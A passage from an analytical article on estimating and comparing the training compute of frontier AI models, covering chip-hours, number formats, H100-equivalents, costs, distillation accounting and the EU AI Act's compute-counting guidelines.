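These calculations treat the errors as independent. If two estimates rely on the same uncertain quantity, an error in it can affect both equally and cancel out in the ratio.

Hardware figures are available for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4. According to an analysis of leaked data by the research company SemiAnalysis, cited in Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. You says that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so the run was equivalent to roughly 790,000 H100-days. GPT-4.5 took between 3.6 and 16.5 million H100-days, which makes the ratio between 4.5 and 21, with a middle value of about 10. This calculation leaves out utilisation, so it works only if utilisation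 was similar in the two runs. Assuming 30% for both would give the same ratio, even if one run had actually achieved 40% and the other 25%.

OpenAI's staff gave a similar figure. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, Tootoonchian said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump", and a speaker explained that each whole version number of GPT stood for a 100-fold increase, so half a version would be about tenfold, the square root of 100. Tootoonchian was describing a goal rather than a measurement, and he seems to have meant ten times GPT-4. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also suggests a possible tenfold increase, but over GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's estimates, ten times GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and ten times GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10^26. Both are within the hardware range for GPT-4.5.

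Errors cancel much less between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because the GPT-4.5 estimate comes from chips and days and the GPT-5 estimate from parameters and tokens. An error in utilisation therefore affects only GPT-4.5. If OpenAI achieved 50% utilisation rather than 30%, every ratio in the first table would fall by 40%. GPT-5's RL estimate is a share of its pretraining estimate, so an error in the model's size shifts both in the same direction and the two errors can't offset each other.

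RL runs less efficiently than pretraining, so GPT-5 looks larger relative to GPT-4.5 in chip-hours than in operations. Suppose GPT-5's RL took as many operations as its pretraining but ran at half the utilisation, and that OpenAI pretrained both models on H100s at 30% utilisation. GPT-5 would then have taken about 84 million H100-hours, compared with 86 million for the low estimate of GPT-4.5. The ratio of GPT-5 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.98 in chip-hours, compared with 0.65 in operations. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore safer for operations than for chip-hours.

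### Later evidence and the closed models of 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a compute figure for either model since then, and Epoch AI does not appear to have withdrawn its argument. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute as detailed as those for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, which is compatible with almost any ratio of Astra's training compute to GPT-4.5's.

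Outsiders know more about the company's total resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and inference. These estimates limit how large any one training run could have been, but don't determine its actual size.

An estimate from hardware may become possible. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in March 2026 that OpenAI was training a new model at its first site in Abilene, Texas, and says this was probably GPT-6. An analyst who knew the number of chips at Abilene and the dates of the run could repeat the calculation made for GPT-4.5. The analyst would also need to know how OpenAI divided the time between pretraining and RL, because the two call for different assumptions about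 utilisation.

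## Converting chips and chip-hours into a common unit

An outsider who knew how many chips OpenAI used at Abilene would need four more facts to estimate GPT-6's training compute: the type of chip, the format of the numbers it multiplied, the length of the run and the utilisation (the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work). Developers often announce only the number of chips.

### From chips to operations

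A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it computes in, which outsiders may have to guess. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an image model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days). It did not report the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers.

The number format matters because chips process shorter numbers faster. BF16, for years the usual format for training large models, uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers are also less precise. FP8 can represent at most 256 different values and FP4 only 16, so developers who train in a short format usually keep the most sensitive calculations in a longer one.

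The table gives Nvidia's rated peak performance for three generations of GPU, the type of chip it sells for AI. Blackwell is the generation after the H100, and the Blackwell figures are for the version in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks.

| GPU | BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 peak | FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | Not supported | Not supported |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

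Nvidia also advertises peaks twice as high as these, which apply only with "sparsity". If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Developers rarely train large language models this way, so the doubled figure is wrong for estimating training compute. It is easy to use by mistake because the H100's BF16 peak with sparsity, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, is the same as its FP8 peak without sparsity.

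The utilisation also has to be a percentage of the peak for the same number format. Each of DeepSeek's chips performed 385 trillion useful FLOP/s when training V3, which is 39% of the BF16 peak but only 19% of the FP8 peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 39%, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, would double the estimate.

When a run mixes the two formats, its effective peak is somewhere in between. If a share f of the operations are in FP8 and the rest in BF16, and FP8 is twice as fast, the effective peak is

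BF16 peak ÷ (1 − f/2)

With 80% of the operations in FP8, an H100's effective peak is about 1,650 trillion FLOP/s.

Developers often don't disclose the number format they used. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, Epoch AI thinks the missing information about precision could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 and gets twice as many operations from the same chips can report twice the compute. The increase is real in that the model can process twice as many tokens. If the developer instead trains on the same number of tokens in half the time, the operations stay the same and the chip-hours halve.

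### H100-equivalents

An analyst converts a cluster to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak throughput and dividing by the peak throughput of an H100. The result depends on the number format used for each peak, as the table shows for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

| Peak used for Blackwell | Peak used for the H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | About 250,000 |
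| FP8 | FP8 | About 250,000 |
| FP4 | FP8 (the fastest format on each chip) | About 510,000 |
| FP4 | BF16 | About 1 million |
| FP4 with sparsity | BF16 | About 2 million |

The first two rows are the fairest for most training runs because they compare the same format on both chips. The third makes sense if the developer trains in FP4 on the new chips and FP8 on the old ones. The last is an advertising figure, since it combines a shorter format with a feature that training rarely uses.

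Multiplying each peak by the number of bits in the format avoids the problem. The result is called total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in US export controls. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either BF16 or FP8, and a Blackwell GPU scores 40,000 in all three of its formats, so the ratio is always about 2.5. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts the development of AI, uses TPP to calculate H100-equivalents. The drawback is that TPP leaves out the extra operations a developer gains by switching to shorter numbers, which a count in FLOP would include.

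An H100-equivalent describes rated speed, whichever peak an analyst chooses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that actual performance may vary.

### Why power and money give different multiples

OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, which grew 9.5 times, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that over the same two years its capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 17 times, from 103,000 to 1.74 million. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so on these figures the power OpenAI needed for each H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 to 1.1 in 2025.

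Neither multiple is exact. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, power could have increased by a factor of 7 to 13. Epoch AI derived the H100-equivalents from the power figures and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, so any error in the 0.2-gigawatt figure affects both multiples.

The same thing happens when a developer replaces one chip with another. According to Epoch AI, a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need about 128 megawatts. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 194 megawatts. Swapping one for the other leaves the number of chips unchanged, raises the power by half and raises the BF16 peak 2.5 times. (These figures leave out cooling, and the rack includes some networking equipment that the server does not.)

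Energy estimates add another set of assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. It started from the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and similar losses, then took three quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their maximum. Epoch AI's documentation describes a general method that uses 1.82 and 1.08 for those two multipliers. With those values, the same chip-hours would have used about 250 gigawatt-hours.

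Spending is harder to convert because both chips and their prices change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts were that OpenAI's electrical power would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 during the year, which Epoch AI thought would mean about four times as many H100-equivalents. Chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute usually grows faster than spending.

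Cost can also overstate the increase in compute. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to the same analysis, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for a limited supply. At the higher price, repeating an old run on the same type of chip would cost 30% more for the same compute, and spending ten times as much would buy only 7.7 times as many chip-hours.

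### From Grok 2 to Grok 3

By the time Grok 3 launched in February 2025, Musk's claim of ten times the compute for its pretraining had become a range of 10 to 15 times. Press reports contain at least four ways to calculate the multiple, with results between 5 and 15.

The most useful comparison is in chip-hours. Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* reported that Grok 3 took 200 million GPU-hours on more than 100,000 H100s, ten times as many GPU-hours as Grok 2. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributed the comparison to xAI, so the company's "10x" may have been a multiple of chip-hours.

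The reported total of 200 million chip-hours is consistent with the dates. Fortune reported that Colossus came online at the start of September 2024, and pretraining finished about 125 days later, in early January. In that time, 100,000 chips could have supplied at most 300 million chip-hours. All of them running for 83 days would supply the reported total.

Chip counts for Grok 2 vary much more. In 2024 Musk said that it used around 20,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a dramatised account of the Grok 3 launch whose quotations may not be exact, an engineer recalls that xAI could barely get 8,000 chips running at a time, and Musk replies that this was more like 6,500 after allowing for 80% efficiency. Perhaps xAI planned to use 20,000 chips but managed to run only 8,000.

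| What the comparison counts | Grok 2 | Grok 3 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, using Musk's 2024 figure | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
| Chip-hours | 20 million (implied) | 200 million | 10 |
| Chips running at once | 8,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 |
| "Effective" chips for Grok 2, all chips for Grok 3 | 6,500 | 100,000 | 15 |
| Operations, as estimated by Epoch AI | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 15 |

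Musk's figure of 15 probably corresponds to the fourth row. If so, the comparison slightly favors Grok 3, because it reduces only Grok 2's chip count for inefficiency. Reducing both counts by 20% gives 12.5 again.

All the chip counts are compatible with ten times the chip-hours, because the runs could have lasted for different lengths of time. To reach 20 million chip-hours in the earlier run, xAI would have had to run 20,000 chips for 42 days or 8,000 chips for 104 days. Grok 3's 83-day run would then have used five times as many chips for twice as long, or 12.5 times as many for about 80% as long.

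The number of chips at the site in February 2025 does not show how many were used to pretrain Grok 3. *Grok 3 Scales Up* mentioned 200,000 H100s, 25 times Grok 2's 8,000, alongside the pretraining claim. But Shilov, writing when pretraining had just finished, described the expansion to 200,000 as still to come.

Epoch AI's estimates of operations are consistent with Musk's figure of 15 but can't confirm it. Epoch AI based them partly on statements by Musk and xAI, so they aren't independent evidence. The estimates are also uncertain. Even if each were accurate to within a factor of three, the best grade in Epoch AI's database, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 70.

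Judging by the chip-hours, the Grok 3 estimate looks more doubtful than the Grok 2 estimate. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 20 million H100-hours come to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. At the same utilisation, 200 million hours would give 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. To reach the estimated 4.6 × 10^26 in that time, the chips would have had to run at an implausibly high 65% of their BF16 peak or a plausible 32% of their FP8 peak. Alternatively, they might have run almost continuously from September to January, which would have required only 43% of their BF16 peak.

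The company's tenfold figure is therefore safer. If xAI used the same number format and achieved the same utilisation for both models, ten times the chip-hours means ten times the operations. For a 15-fold increase, each chip must have done about 50% more useful work per hour for Grok 3. A move to FP8 could explain that, but xAI hasn't said whether it made one.

### GPT-6 Astra and the next 400,000 chips

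According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

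OpenAI didn't name the type of GPU, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72" (Soha, *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*). Huang must have meant 100,000 GPUs, though PC Gamer took him to mean 100,000 racks. At 72 GPUs each, that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw about 14 GW before cooling, when OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW.

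If Astra used 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, it used as many chips as xAI used to pretrain Grok 3, but with about 2.5 times the total BF16 peak. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is consistent with Brockman's remark. Astra would then have used 1 to 2.5 times as many chips as GPT-4.5, or 2.5 to 6.3 times as many in H100-equivalents.

None of this gives the run's total compute. The table shows how much compute 100,000 chips could provide under invented but possible conditions. The first row is meant to resemble a short run of mostly RL.

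| Length of run and utilisation | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days at 10% of BF16 peak | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90 days at 30% of BF16 peak | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90 days at 30% of FP8 peak | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 120 days at 50% of FP8 peak | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The Blackwell figures differ by a factor of 40. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. It gave no source for the duration, and the cost is just the product of 100,000 GPUs, that duration and an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no duration, number format or total. OpenAI has said that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. If these models ran on the same chips, they used some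 of the chip-hours.

The figures can still rule out some claims. If Astra took ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP on the middle estimate, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would need about 310 days at 30% of their BF16 peak. To finish in the 90 to 120 days that Infobae reported, they would have to run at 39–51% of their FP8 peak. Such utilization is possible for pretraining but would be surprising for a run with a lot of RL.

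In the same post, Huang wrote that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. 박 (2026) noted in the Korean news report *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* that Huang didn't say what the chips were for, when they would start work, or whether they had anything to do with Astra. Infobae described this as a future training run four times the size of Astra's, but OpenAI might use many of the chips for experiments or to serve customers.

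If OpenAI used all 400,000 GPUs for one run, and they were the same type of Blackwell, they would amount to about a million H100-equivalents in BF16. The run would use four times Astra's compute only if it also lasted as long and achieved the same utilisation. Ten times Astra's compute would require a run two and a half times as long, or faster chips.

Infobae also estimated that 400,000 GPUs would need about 1.2 GW, assuming that cooling and other losses add 50% to the power the racks draw. With the 20% that Epoch AI assumed for Colossus, the figure would be about 0.9 GW. If a reader compared the 1.2 GW with an estimate for another site that used 20%, part of the apparent growth would come from the different overhead assumptions.

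### Checking Grok 4's chip-hours against its operations

For Grok 4, Epoch AI has published estimates of both chip-hours and operations, so it is possible to check one against the other. One Epoch AI page gives 246 million H100-hours, and another gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the second by the first gives the speed of each chip:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (2.46 × 10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

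That is 57% of the H100's BF16 peak, which is above Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% for large training runs, or 29% of its FP8 peak, which is just below that range. Epoch AI's account of the chip-hours doesn't include a number format or utilisation, so it doesn't explain the difference.

BF16 looks even less likely when RL is included. xAI's chart showed about as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4. If that meant equal chip-hours, and RL ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, an average utilisation of 57% would require 76% during pretraining. The same calculation for FP8 gives 38%, which is quite ordinary. If xAI did 80% of the operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16, pretraining would have needed about 46% of the effective peak.

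The chip-hours may instead be too low. The press reported that xAI used 200 million chip-hours to pretrain Grok 3. If that figure is right, and Grok 4 had the same pretraining and an equal amount of chip time for RL, Grok 4 took about 400 million. At 40% of the BF16 peak for pretraining and 20% for RL, that comes to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, reasonably close to Epoch AI's total. But at around $2 per H100-hour, the run would have cost about $800 million rather than the $490 million Epoch AI estimates.

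So either xAI did most of the arithmetic in FP8, or Grok 4 took many more chip-hours than Epoch AI thinks, or the total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is too high. Which explanation is right affects comparisons with other models. Epoch AI's hardware figures for GPT-4.5 give about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% of the BF16 peak, so a total of 5 × 10^26 would make Grok 4's compute 2.5 times as large. Applying the same 30% to Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours gives 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which lowers the multiple to 1.3.

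## What belongs to the run: base models, synthetic data, experiments and legal definitions

Outsiders can't reconcile the estimates for Grok 4 because they don't know its number format or exact chip-hours. xAI could look those up in its logs, but it would still have to decide which operations belong to Grok 4. A developer may start from another company's model, train on text that a larger model wrote, abandon a run halfway, or carry out hundreds of experiments beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether to include the compute used in each of these cases, and the laws and databases that rely on training compute also differ.

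### Base models from another company

The argument for counting a base model's compute is that much of what the finished model can do comes from the earlier training run, since the new developer starts from the base model's parameters and adjusts them. Leaving that run out of the total would make the finished model appear to need far less compute than it did. Epoch AI's database therefore includes the base model's compute in a model's total and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

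The argument against including the base model's compute is that the total is then a poor measure of what the new developer did. It also causes double counting: if three companies build on a base model that took 10^25 FLOP, adding up their totals counts that run three times. The new developer also may not know how much compute the base model took.

A multiple can work with or without the base model's compute if the developer treats both models the same way. Problems arise when a company moves from borrowed base models to its own pretraining, as Cursor may be doing with SpaceXAI. Suppose the baseline for their "10x more total compute" is Composer 2.5, and that Moonshot used half of the compute behind that model. Ten times the total would then be 20 times what Cursor itself used.

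The number of models above a compute threshold also depends on whether models that share a base are counted separately. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but counts only models with a new training run of their own. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A regulator that counted every release separately would get a higher total.

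### Teachers and the text they write

In strict distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model has written. In both cases, the teacher or the model writing the text does a forward pass for each token, which takes about 2N FLOP.

Compute is used in three places: training the teacher, generating its outputs, and training the student. An invented example shows how much these amounts can differ. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion active parameters. The student trains on those and on 8 trillion tokens of human text.

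- Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Writing the synthetic data takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the teacher takes 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens for all its users over its lifetime, the student used 2% of them. Dividing the teacher's training compute by share of use therefore assigns 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student. The last column of the table compares the student with a predecessor of the same size trained on 10 trillion tokens of human text.

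| What the count includes | Student's total | Multiple of the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 |
| The same, plus writing the data | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 |
| The same, plus the teacher's training by share of use | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 |
| Student's training, writing the data and the teacher's training in full | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 53 |

Only the last row is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the second row, writing a fifth of the data took more compute than training the student on all of it. The teacher uses 2N FLOP to produce a token and the student uses 6N to learn from it, where N is each model's own number of active parameters, so writing a token takes more compute than learning from it whenever the teacher has over three times as many active parameters as the student. If the developer also threw away half of what the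 teacher wrote, writing the data would take twice as much compute.

The reason to count the teacher's compute in full is that a student trained with little compute can inherit much of the ability of a teacher trained with far more. Epoch AI makes this case in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, citing DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher would raise DistilBERT's total about 34-fold. A compute threshold meant to identify capable models could easily miss a student like this if only the student's own training counted toward it.

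But counting all of the teacher's compute overstates the compute behind the student. It would add the same 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to every student's total, including students that learned very little from the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example probably can't do everything its teacher can.

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students by their share of its use avoids double counting, but nobody knows the shares until the teacher is out of use. If the teacher ends up generating 400 trillion tokens rather than 100 trillion, the student's share falls from 2% to 0.5%, which lowers the student's compute total long after its release. The developer also may not know how much compute the teacher's training took. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude through distillation. MiniMax could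 hardly have known how much compute had gone into Claude, even though it could count the exchanges.

The most practical choice seems to be to count the compute used to write the synthetic data and to name the teacher model separately. The developer can at least estimate that compute when it releases the model, and the amount can be significant. Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of the model's pretraining compute, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Some borderline cases remain. Developers use models to filter data, to rewrite it and, for Kimi K2, to generate whole practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. A count of the tokens in the final dataset would miss most of that work.

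### Abandoned runs

Leaving out abandoned runs understates the compute used in development, and the developer may have learned something from them. The argument for leaving them out is that they don't necessarily make the model better. If two developers finish with identical models, but one of them first used 10^25 FLOP on a failed attempt, a total that includes the failure would make that developer's model look more advanced.

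It is not always obvious what counts as abandoned. Training programs regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that the developer can return to one if something goes wrong. Suppose a developer notices a fault 60% of the way through a run and goes back to the checkpoint at 40%. By the end, the chips have done 120% of the planned work, but the finished model is the product of only 100%. The 6ND rule with the planned number of tokens gives the lower figure, while an estimate from chip-hours gives the higher one unless someone subtracts the lost time. A comparison that used chip-hours for this run and 6ND for a smooth run of the same planned size would wrongly make this run look 20% larger.

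### Experiments

Before a large run, developers test designs, data and settings at smaller scales. The results determine what goes into the final run, so there is a good case for including experiments in the cost of a model. But most experiments don't belong to one model. A better way of filtering data may improve every model the company makes for years, and any way of dividing its cost among them is arbitrary. Companies therefore tend to report research spending as a total for the year.

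Denain and Wu used such totals to estimate what share of research and development (R&D) compute goes to final runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis. The last column below shows each company's spending multiplied by its estimated share.

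| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, since a company pays for training some months before a release. They took each model's training compute in FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, converted it to chip-hours and multiplied that by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They ran 50,000 simulations, varying the uncertain quantities. Each used the same price and set of utilisation assumptions for all the models, so errors in these don't average out across models.

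MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow the cost of training it to between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but not any hardware it owns.

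OpenAI's figure has different weaknesses. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. With three years, total spending would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would be 8%. The $480 million estimate for final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for that model's chips, training days and hourly price give a middle estimate of about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for final runs.

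All three percentages are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' share of operations would be

0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.904 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

Even if utilisation were a quarter, final runs' share of the compute would rise to only about 30%.

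Denain and Wu also consider whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share of R&D spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. The study covers only three companies, with wide uncertainty about each, so it is much better evidence that final runs take a minority of R&D spending than it is for any explanation of the differences between companies.

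### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of confusing the cost of a final run with the cost of development is DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million chip-hours for pretraining, the long-text stage and post-training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek wrote that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data.

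In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, many investors and commentators took the figure as the cost of developing a model to rival OpenAI's. Some compared it with the billions American companies were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, partly because investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips.

The size of the apparent gap depended almost entirely on which American figure people chose. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 is about 900 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but it covers a year of research on many models. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run is about 70 times DeepSeek's figure, and GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. In his essay that month, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That suggests a ratio between about 4 and 10, for a model trained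 some months earlier.

Amodei also cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. Some critics used such estimates to argue that the $5.6 million figure was false. But DeepSeek can keep using its chips for other work, so their purchase price isn't the cost of one run. The $5.6 million figure likewise isn't the cost of a research programme.

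The figure doesn't include R1's training either. At the same $2 an hour, the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek later listed for R1 would add about $294,000. DeepSeek also may not have paid $2 an hour. With Denain and Wu's range of prices, V3's final run would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

There is no good public figure for V3's full development cost. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, $5.6 million would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's share could easily lie outside the range of those three companies.

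### When final runs shrink and budgets grow

The compute used for a final training run can fall while total R&D compute rises. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, with a middle estimate of about a quarter as much. Over roughly the same period, its spending on R&D compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 1.8 times as much. If chips became about 30% more cost-effective during the year, as they typically have, the 2025 spending would buy about 2.3 times as much compute as the 2024 spending.

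So "OpenAI cut its training compute by three quarters" and "OpenAI more than doubled its development compute" could both be true, because the first compares two models and the second compares two years. The $9 billion also paid for other models and for research that may not have led to any release, so it wasn't the cost of developing GPT-5.

If OpenAI had spent the same $480 million on final runs in 2025 as in 2024, the share of its R&D compute spending that went to final runs would have fallen from 9.6% to 5.3%. An analyst who assumed that final runs always take a tenth of that spending would have overestimated their cost by almost a factor of two.

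### What the European guidelines count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that puts the model on the market, must then test the model for such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. The threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include.

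The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then go through most of the disputed items.

| Item | Does it count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold? |
|---|---|
| Base model whose parameters the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
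| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models or value models | No |
| Experiments and research that only teach people something | No |
| Safety testing and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating part of the forward pass to save memory | No |

The guidelines illustrate the rule on discarded data with a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The developer has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. The same reasoning seems to apply to discarded rollouts, although the guidelines don't set out a separate count for RL. If it does apply, a run that keeps one rollout in four should count 14N per trained token rather than 8N.

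For the student in the earlier example, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the compute for generating the teacher's text but not for training the teacher. If another company had published the same 2 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, though the model would be identical. The European Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

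Lawyers have read the rule on distillation differently. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller distilled version still counts as a general-purpose model if the original did. That appears to conflict with excluding the teacher's training from the distilled model's compute count. The explanation may be that the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from its own large pretraining run as the same model. A distilled version could then inherit the original's legal status without counting the teacher's compute. This explanation wouldn't cover a student made by a different company.

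Providers can use any estimation method they believe to be accurate within 30%. That margin is narrow compared with those of outside estimates, but it still makes multiples uncertain. If a developer reported 10^25 FLOP for an old model and 10^26 for a new one, each accurate within 30%, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 5 to 19.

### The one-third rule

The guidelines have a different test for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will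 fall below the limit.

Cursor's Composer 1.5 is probably an exception, because its post-training reportedly took more compute than the base model's pretraining. Even if that is true only in chip-hours, and RL ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, post-training would still have used about half as many operations as pretraining. Under the Commission's test, that would normally make Cursor the provider of Composer 1.5 in the EU.

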